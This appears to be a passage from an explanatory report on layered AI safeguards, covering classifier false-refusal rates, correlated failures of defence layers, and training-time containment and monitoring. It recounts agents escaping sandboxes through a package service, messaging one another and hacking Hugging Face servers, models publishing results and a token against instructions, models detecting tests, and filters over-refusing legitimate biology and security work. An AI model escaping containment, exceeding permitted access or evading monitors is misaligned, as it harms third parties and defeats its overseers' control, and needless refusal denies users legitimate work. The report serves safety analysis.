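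|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is large and easy to verify. Anthropic estimates that the combined system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The evidence for greater robustness is encouraging but more limited. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the rate for separate filters, they would have found about four vulnerabilities in that many attempts, so chance could account for some of the difference. Contest results can also overstate a system's robustness. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the contest found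 one using automated tools and considerable effort.

Cunningham and colleagues don't report a miss rate for the combined system. Their rate of vulnerabilities per thousand attempts counts methods that worked on most of the test questions, not individual harmful requests. The nearest figure is for the probe alone, which let about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attacks succeed when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a new defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

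Anthropic reports an 87% drop in false refusals from the original system by comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase measured in 2025. The table compares the systems more directly. It shows that separate filters refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month's trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and covers everything the system would have refused, harmful or not. At that rate, it would refuse 5,000 of every 10 million requests. If only 100 of the 10 million were seriously harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 98% of those refusals would be mistakes.

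### Blurred boundaries in biology and security

A false-refusal rate averaged over all traffic doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. Someone asking for recipes will rarely trigger a weapons filter, but a toxicologist may trigger one every day. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what the policy should allow. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and more training data won't help a classifier distinguish a vaccine maker from an attacker when both ask how to grow it. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the policy to describe harmless uses in more detail. The August 2026 update reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday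 health, educational and clinical questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and the company acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

The company checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement doesn't give a miss rate. Outsiders can therefore see how much the update helped legitimate users, but not how much more harmful material it may let through.

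Cybersecurity has the same problem, since a defender looking for a weakness in a program does much the same work as an attacker. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a security research team at IBM, complaining that Fable 5 refused "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) cites the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of refusals like these. It also reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session after changes in September 2026.

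### Harm spread over many requests

A classifier can judge only the text it receives. Giving it the whole conversation helps when harm builds up over several messages, but only a search of the logs can connect questions spread across separate conversations or accounts. Gradual escalation is harder to detect even within one conversation. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, one probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns.

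Harm can also build up without an attacker. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) discuss tutoring, therapy and care, where a model may drift into inappropriate advice even though each reply looks acceptable. A filter that scores one reply at a time would miss this drift. They propose a second model that follows the whole interaction and can have a reply rewritten or redirected. They have tried it in settings that include autism therapy at home, but they don't claim absolute guarantees, because the second model has to judge social situations that are hard to define.

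Long, complicated tasks give a filter more chances to intervene. In a simplified model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process has about a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers to all ten. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak removes the protection that multiple steps provide, because a method that works on one step will probably work on the others.

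### Unfamiliar inputs and drift

Classifiers do worst on text unlike their training examples. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that moderation classifiers learn from fixed categories and limited labelled data, which can leave gaps in other languages and in subtler kinds of harm. Sharma and colleagues translated their training examples, but this narrows the gap only for the languages a developer includes.

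Classifiers can miss attacks simply because the input is long. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short requests, then tested them on very long ones filled with computer code, some approaching a million tokens. A simple probe that averages its scores over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks, since a short harmful passage hardly changes the average. The probe they selected averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result, and it missed only 3%. Some other designs flagged too many harmless long inputs, in one case 82% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model used as a text classifier, missed 55% of the long attacks. Training a probe on long inputs also worked well, but it took 22 times the resources.

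A filter can also get worse without anyone changing it, because the model or its users change. A probe's weights fit the internal states of one model, so a developer has to train a new probe for each new model. If users start attaching whole code repositories or connecting the model to their email, the classifier has to judge material that its developer never used to set the threshold. Bengio and colleagues found in their 2025 update that the effectiveness of safeguards varies across time and applications. A developer may also need to change the policy when a new model can do more harm. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it was more skilled at cybersecurity. Because the safeguards had improved, Fable 5.1 still produced fewer false flags than Fable 5 had at its release, though its filters remained more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Opus 5.

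## How layers combine and fail together

Every safeguard described so far misses some harmful requests, so developers use several at once in the hope that one will stop what another lets through. This practice, called defence in depth, is standard in nuclear power and other industries where a single failure could be disastrous. Extra layers add less protection when they miss the same requests.

### The product rule

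Suppose any layer can block a request on its own, so a harmful request succeeds only if every layer misses it. Suppose also that the misses are independent, meaning that a harmful request that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other harmful request to get past the next. The chance that all the layers miss is then the product of their miss rates. If two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests, 0.25% get past both. A third layer with the same miss rate lowers this to 0.0125%, or one in 8,000.

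Mediocre layers can make a strong stack, but only if their failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If all ten fail in exactly the same cases, the combination still fails 10% of the time, and a single technique with a failure rate of 1% would be safer.

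The product rule doesn't apply to the cascades described in the previous section, where a miss by either check lets a harmful request through. A cascade therefore misses more harmful requests than its first check would if it could block requests by itself.

### Shared causes and the beta-factor model

Layers often miss the same request for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a simple way to calculate the effect, the beta-factor model. The model splits each component's probability of failure into a fraction, β, from causes shared with the rest of its group, and a remainder from causes of its own. In this model, any shared cause makes the whole group fail.

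Take layers that each miss 5% of harmful requests, and assume that a fifth of those misses have a shared cause, so β is 0.2. The shared cause then accounts for 1% of harmful requests, and each layer misses another 4% for its own reasons. The stack fails when the shared cause occurs or when all the layers happen to miss separately:

- Two layers: 1% + (4% × 4%) = 1.16%
- Three layers: 1% + (4% × 4% × 4%) = about 1.01%

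The pair lets through nearly five times as much as the product rule predicts, and the trio about 80 times as much. The third layer barely helps, and a hundred more would barely help either. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), which proposes a control architecture for generative AI, proves more generally that adding layers cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below the probability of the shared cause. To get below 1% in this example, a developer would have to make the shared cause less likely.

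With three or more layers, the beta-factor model can be too pessimistic, because it ignores causes that defeat two layers and leave another working. If half of each layer's shared misses involved only one other layer, the three together would let through about 0.54% instead of 1.01%. Nuclear operators typically use more detailed models that count such cases, but the simple one is still useful where data on shared failures are scarce, according to the NRC's handbook. Such data are scarce for AI safeguards. The NRC's analysts had records of 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021, whereas the figure of a fifth used here is an assumption.

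### Requests that are hard for every layer

Layers can also fail together because some requests are harder to judge than others. As *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) recounts, Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty are enough to make independently developed versions of a program fail on the same cases.

Suppose one harmful request in ten is hard to recognise, and each of two filters misses 41% of the hard requests and 1% of the easy ones. Each filter then misses 5% overall. Even if the filters share no components and their mistakes on any particular request are independent, the pair lets through about 1.7% of harmful requests, nearly seven times what the product rule predicts. Almost all of these are hard requests. A third such filter would lower the figure to about 0.7%, a much smaller proportional reduction than the product rule predicts.

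Eslamimehr gives a formula for two layers that covers both shared causes and shared difficulty. It uses the correlation between the layers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If each layer misses 5% of harmful requests, a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 0.25% to about 0.73%. The beta-factor example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19. A developer can check for correlated misses by running both layers on the same 1,000 harmful requests. Independent layers would both miss two or three on average, while those in the beta-factor example would both miss about 12.

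### False refusals add up

A legitimate request has to get past every layer, so each layer adds false refusals. Three independent layers that each wrongly block 0.5% of legitimate requests together block about 1.5%. A service that receives 10 million legitimate requests would wrongly refuse about 149,000 of them with three layers, compared with 50,000 with one.

Shared causes of error increase misses, but they reduce total false refusals because the layers sometimes block the same legitimate requests. If a fifth of each layer's false refusals had a common cause, the three layers together would block about 1.3% of legitimate requests. Making layers more diverse therefore tends to reduce misses and increase false refusals.

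One compromise is to block a request only if at least two of the three layers flag it. If the layers are independent, this would cut false refusals to less than 0.01% but raise the share of harmful requests let through from 0.0125% to about 0.7%. Both rates are lower than a single layer's. But voting also depends on the layers making different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 language models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but correct models were often outvoted.

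All 15 models were wrong on the other 1.6%. If each model independently got half the questions wrong, all 15 would be wrong on only about one question in 33,000.

### What layers in an AI stack share

The written policy is probably the easiest shared cause of failure to overlook. If it omits a hazard, the input filter, the output filter and the people who review flagged conversations may all let that hazard through while following the policy correctly. Extra training examples won't fix this if the developer labels them under the same policy. Classifiers trained on the same set of examples also share any gaps in that set.

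The layers may also share a base model. If a company builds its filter from a smaller model in the same family as its main model, both may have the same weaknesses, including any backdoor an attacker planted in shared pretraining data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an input that fools a model may also fool a judge model from the same provider. An activation probe depends on the main model even more directly, because it reads that model's internal states. Further training that weakens the model's refusals could also change those states and make the probe unreliable.

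Several layers can have the same blind spot for a language or file format. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of Telugu, an Indian language, written in another alphabet. If the input classifier can't interpret the text, the output classifier probably can't either. Multiplying the layers' miss rates measured in English would therefore overstate the protection Indian users get.

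Eslamimehr adds infrastructure to the list. Several filters may run on one cloud service or depend on the same software to carry out their decisions. They may also have one owner, who can relax all their thresholds at once under commercial pressure. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and seven conditions that could undermine them, including an unwillingness to accept the trade-offs safety requires and a sudden jump in AI capability. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable differences. Their analysis is theoretical and covers alignment techniques, not filters.

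### Evidence from language models

Many safeguards are themselves language models, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

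When both models in a pair were wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but on Helm only by about two percentage points. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when 20 models rated how well applicants' résumés matched job descriptions.

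These results make it risky to assume that filters from different suppliers are independent. But the 60% figure can't serve as β, or as the chance that a second filter misses what the first one missed, because Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both have failed. A filter that decides only whether to block has just one way to miss a harmful request, so what matters is how often two filters miss the same request. The leaderboard questions also tested general knowledge and were not designed to deceive the models.

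Their experiment with models as judges is closer to how safeguards work. Models grading other models' answers overrated those less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. An output filter built from a language model could make the same kind of mistake if it shares the false belief that produced the answer.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studies seven jailbreak defences on one open-weight model, including text filters, a safety classifier and two activation probes. The researchers trained both probes on one dataset and attached them at different points inside the model. The two probes' failures had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.646. If two layers each had a 5% miss rate and their failures on the same prompts were this correlated, together they would let through about 3.3% of attacks, so the second layer would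 stop only about a third of what the first missed.

However, the 0.646 comes from attacking each probe separately, so it shows that the two tend to be vulnerable on the same harmful tasks, not that one prompt gets past both. It was also only 0.026 above the level expected without a shared mechanism, so most of the overlap may come from some tasks being harder to defend against. The pairs that appeared to share a mechanism changed with how the researchers labelled the results. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* examined language-model judges that screen the actions of AI agents, pairing judges from different vendors, and its data could not separate a shared mechanism from task difficulty either. The overlap matters to someone deciding how many layers to use whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause, because replacing a shared component won't help much if the requests themselves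 are hard to defend against.

### Making layers fail differently

Giving layers different inputs can make their failures less alike. A rewording that gets past a text filter doesn't change the account that sent it, and a log review can examine many conversations together. Cunningham and colleagues' results from combining a probe with a text classifier support this approach.

Combining different methods helps because an attack that defeats one may not defeat another. A fixed rule that denies an agent access to a file works however persuasive the request is, although it does nothing about harmful advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* assumes, in a simple model, that access controls stop 98% of attempts to retrieve unauthorised data and none of the other threats. A stack of five layers can therefore have only two or three that apply to a particular hazard. The product rule,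 which multiplies the layers' failure rates, should include only those layers.

Separate teams or suppliers are less likely to repeat each other's errors, but their products can still share a design, as the NRC notes about manufacturers of plant equipment. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, pumps driven by electric motors and by steam turbines failed through the same kind of part, the packing that seals the pump. Physical and organisational separation seems to help. A preliminary review of the NRC's 341 common-cause events found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. For AI, a second supplier may add little diversity if it licenses the same base model or buys the same training examples as the first. The same concern applies across an industry if many companies adopt one design.

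Developers should also vary what happens when a layer breaks down. If every filter lets requests through when it times out, one outage can disable them all. If every filter blocks requests instead, the outage stops the whole service. A limit on an agent's permissions can keep working while the filters are offline, and it restricts the damage from requests they miss.

Ramnauth and colleagues point out that heavy layering can slow responses and frustrate users, and that many of the added checks are error-prone. Each new method also needs its own test data and upkeep, and an outside supplier may need access to users' conversations. Even so, Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favour a technique that fails in different conditions over a more reliable one that shares the existing weaknesses. To see why, suppose the first layer misses 5% of harmful requests. A second layer that misses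 10%, independently of the first, brings the combined miss rate down to 0.5%. A second layer that misses only 2%, all of which the first layer also misses, brings it down only to 2%.

### The Swiss cheese model

People who design guardrails often explain defence in depth with the Swiss cheese model, which comes from accident research and is associated with the psychologist James Reason. Each safeguard is a slice, its weaknesses are the holes, and an accident happens when holes in every slice line up. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applied the model to whole organisations, with safety culture, trial attacks and information security among the slices. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) used it to recommend "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence".

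Developers have to test the assumption that guardrails fail independently. In *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety*, Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues (2024) propose a reference architecture for AI agents with separate guardrails for prompts, plans, memory, tools and final results. They describe the holes, or weaknesses, in these guardrails as "positioned differently across layers", but testing the architecture in operation was outside the scope of their work. Checking an agent at several points gives each guardrail something different to examine, but if all the guardrails use the same classifier, they may still share many weaknesses.

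The picture also suits accidents better than attacks. An accident depends on holes lining up by chance, whereas an attacker can search for a place where they line up and use it repeatedly. In the earlier example with hard and easy requests, the two filters let through 1.7% of an ordinary mix of harmful requests, but an attacker who learned to send only hard ones would get about 17% past both. The research group FAR.AI reports in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that conventional attacks never succeeded against a set of layered defences, but an attack adapted to those defences did.

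Layers can make an attacker's search for a way through longer and more expensive, and each failed attempt gives the developer a chance to notice the attack and close the account. To find out how well the layers would withstand an attacker who adapts to them, a developer has to let skilled testers attack them all together.

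## Safeguards during training, testing and internal use

Before release, a model often runs without several of the safeguards it will later have. There are no customers to vet, the filters may be off, and the model may not yet have learned to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, notes that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. Preventing harm at this stage therefore depends heavily on containment.

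### Why a model needs safeguards before release

An AI agent can act on computers while it is still being trained. In reinforcement learning, a program gives the model tasks, which may involve running code, installing software or using a browser, and rewards success. Training keeps changing the model's behaviour, so last week's test results may not describe how it will behave today.

Testers also remove safeguards on purpose. If a model fails to break into a practice computer, it may lack the skill or have refused, and the developer must know which before deciding how much protection a product needs. OpenAI therefore measures peak hacking ability without the classifiers that restrict such work in its products. This shows the model's abilities more accurately, but some of the most dangerous tests then run with the fewest safeguards.

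Companies also use unreleased models for their own work. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the guardrails of public models, and that a malicious employee could misuse one. A model that writes research code could also sabotage the experiments used to develop its successor, for example by altering numbers or hiding unfavourable results. Nobody has reported such sabotage, but the opportunity is growing as models write more of the code. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote over 80% of its internal code.

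Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Transformer that a failed internal test can be like a new aircraft crashing into people on the ground. In the summer of 2026, a failed internal test affected Hugging Face.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the agents involved in the breach ran on a model meant only for internal research, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. A sandbox was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, and each agent was supposed to work alone.

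The sandbox had one deliberate opening, a package service hosted by OpenAI that agents could use to install software. The service had its own limited connection to the internet and undiscovered security flaws. The agents used it both to get online and to leave messages for one another. The barriers to internet access and to communication between agents therefore had a common-cause failure, because both depended on this service.

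Between 10 and 13 July, agents looking for the test's answers ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

The test itself is part of the explanation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. Earlier training had also rewarded some attempts to cheat by probing the test environment.

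The model's training restrained some agents. Several wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and declined to take part, but others noted that it was probably unauthorised and carried on. Training that makes most agents refuse gives little protection when many agents work in parallel and share what they find. If 99% of agents declined, about ten out of a thousand would still go ahead.

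OpenAI had other safeguards that could have helped, but did not use them in these evaluations. It already monitored the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not here. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding these could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation.

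Leaving out the refusals and classifiers was useful because they would have hidden the model's ability, but there was no need to leave out the monitors, since a monitor that only observes doesn't affect the score. A developer can therefore test a model's full ability while keeping every safeguard that doesn't interfere with the measurement.

People and automated tools noticed signs of trouble for about eight weeks, as the technical report from OpenAI shows:

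| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alerts did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
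| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control | OpenAI took the service offline and fixed known flaws; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and linked its agents to the breach on 20 July |

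Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of these signals and failed to act on others. The June alert is the clearest example of a failure to act, because responders correctly identified the source and still let the run continue. Better detection alone would not have changed that decision. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

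These early warnings have received little outside scrutiny. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, and they published 91 pages. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their work to events between 7 and 13 July. The account of what staff knew in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

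OpenAI also took time to shut everything down. It blocked the evaluation on 20 July and reported that all work on that family of models had stopped by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still in light use. A developer needs a complete record of where a model's copies are running in order to contain it.

### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its agents had escaped their test environment, which should have kept them away from real targets. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions that the agents hacked three organisations.

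Meta has also revealed cases of models gaining access to real organisations during evaluations. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* treats the incidents at the three companies as evidence of a systemic risk across the industry. The incidents make it unlikely that the cause is specific to OpenAI, but they aren't enough to establish how common such incidents are, because the public mostly learns of them when a company investigates and chooses to publish.

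Disclosure of incidents can be slow. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the July breach.

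Damage can also come from ordinary internal work. Transformer describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its benchmark results private but got onto the internet and posted the results on a public code-sharing site. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use after this and other incidents. Publishing test results does little harm, but a model that can do so against instructions could publish something more sensitive.

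### The network lapse of 20 September

By September, OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring. Even so, on 20 September, an internal research model in a training run contacted an external chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The training environment was supposed to have no internet access, but its network filtering had a gap.

TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* presents the quick alert as a success because it let staff investigate during the run. This was a large improvement on July, when weeks passed between the first signs and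 an effective response, but the model still ran for hours after its developer knew that containment had failed.

OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also abandoned further training of the model involved and planned a new run with additional alignment work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

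This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. In August, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

### The cost and speed of monitoring

The monitoring system that caught the September lapse works as a cascade, like many of the filters on public products. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* explains that classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, its reasoning where available and the whole sequence of events. The system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers all tool use.

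OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the model activity it monitors, though the figure varies by type of work. Anthropic estimated about 1% for its latest chat filters. Much of the difference is probably because OpenAI's system investigates long sequences of actions, while Anthropic's filters score short exchanges.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even if everyone meets these targets, up to an hour can pass between the concern surfacing and a pause.

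OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident through its expanded system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, which was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. However, OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. The replay is therefore good evidence that the system would catch a repeat of the incident, but much weaker evidence that it would catch behaviour nobody has seen before.

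Other harms happen faster. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, an internal model published a researcher's access token, a kind of password, in a public repository. Pausing the model an hour later would not have undone this, so monitoring can't replace limits on what a model can reach.

The failed shutdown exposed a separate weakness, which OpenAI addressed in November with a central system called Control Room. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job receives an identifier, and the software that produces the model's output checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. When a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room withdraws the permission, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds.

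OpenAI's research code is a poor place for a critical safeguard because it is decentralised and changes often. The design instead uses the smaller number of central systems that all the models' output passes through, so it doesn't rely on each job to shut itself down. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request until it recovers. The Insider reports that this last rule applied at first only to research on the most advanced models and was due to cover the rest within days.

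The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, so they don't include the time to detect a problem and decide what to do. With the September alert times and an immediate decision to stop, Control Room could have ended the run in under 19 minutes. A responder who spent two hours investigating first would have lost most of that benefit.

All these costs and times are OpenAI's own figures. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and has not said how often the system has stopped a job or how many of those stops followed false alerts. False alerts matter because staff who see many of them may become slower to stop a run, as the on-call staff were in June.

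### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI also changed what a team has to show before training begins or continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that every advanced reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

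The guidelines ask for evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express, the measures include finding and repairing faulty training tasks, and penalising models that exploit the test environment instead of solving the problem. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes and every service a model could access during training. They should store tamper-proof records of what agents did, so that investigators can rely on them later.

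*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the management rules. A colleague who did not write the safety case has to look for gaps in it and write a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. The company should also have a plan ready to pause all training that depends on the safety case if a discovery, such as a new security flaw, undermines it.

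This procedure makes it harder for an inconvenient warning to disappear, as the one in late May did. But the reviewers it names are all senior employees of the company that wants the model finished. The guidelines are meant to offset this by making safety part of leaders' performance assessments and by giving internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the documents.

One of the rules automatically pauses a run when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. It would not have helped on 20 September, because someone acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The paperwork and the technical controls have to develop together because there was no working way to stop the run that day.

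OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It considers the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match because each new level of AI capability can bring unpredicted behaviour. But six weeks later, Control Room required an approved safety case for every research job that involves agents. OpenAI probably applies the term to documents that still fall short of its own ideal, though it may have made rapid progress. Outsiders would have to read a case to know how much assurance it gives.

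### Four layers across three stages

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In a policy post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI set out a broader scheme that also covers models used inside the company and models available to outsiders. The scheme has four layers of protection, and OpenAI refers to sandboxing, monitoring, alignment and system-level controls when describing how they apply. The system-level controls include filters and automatic reviews of a model's actions. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment.

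The research stage depends most on sandboxing and monitoring. OpenAI now separates training from the internet with several barriers, including restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and a perimeter around the whole computing cluster. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to get through them. OpenAI reported in October that these models had found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between isolated tasks. These results support testing containment with models as capable as those it has to hold. They also show that developers need to keep testing whether an "offline" environment really is offline.

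Internal deployment removes much of this isolation, because employees want a model that can do practical work and can connect it to the wider internet and the company's messages, code and infrastructure. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level protection and live monitoring, and looks especially for attempts to get round security limits or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. When OpenAI deploys the model externally, it adds safeguards for outside users.

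Each review assesses whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and the access it will have. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

The move from research to internal use is the hardest to judge because it replaces physical and network barriers with trust in the model's behaviour. Much of the evidence for that trust comes from tests, and a model that detects a test may behave better in it than in actual use. The September guidelines therefore call for developers to track how often models detect that they are being tested and to set levels at which a run may not proceed. OpenAI also evaluates how reliably monitors detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, because a model that leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning is harder to supervise once it has wider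 access.

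## Access tiers, agents and products built on the model

Outside users of the same model don't all get the same safeguards. A developer can put the model in its own chat app, sell it to programmers through an API (an interface that lets their software send requests to the model), offer it on other companies' cloud platforms, and give vetted customers a less restricted version. Each is a separate deployment with its own safeguards, so any report on a model's safeguards needs to specify which deployment it covers.

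A chat app usually comes with standing instructions from its developer, while API customers write their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions in the company's chat app improved the model's handling of harmful requests. API customers start without those instructions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a task when it flags the GPT-6 Astra model for possibly exceeding its authority. People using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops.

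### One model, several levels of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic released both on 1 September 2026, Fable for general use and Mythos for vetted customers. Mythos has looser limits in biology and cybersecurity. At launch, only certain US organisations could get Mythos, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

On most interfaces, when classifiers flag a cybersecurity request to Fable, the request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired consistently in Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so the company concluded that Fable gives no more help with such work than Opus 4.8. This conclusion depends on the classifiers still firing when someone tries to avoid them.

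Mythos also powers Claude Security, which scans a company's code for weaknesses and suggests fixes for people to review. Every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security. The product limits what people can do with the model, rather than who can use it, as vetting does.

OpenAI released Astra in stages after judging that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the first users were organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted cybersecurity work, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers due to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that this group included the US government and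 others responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name the organisations.

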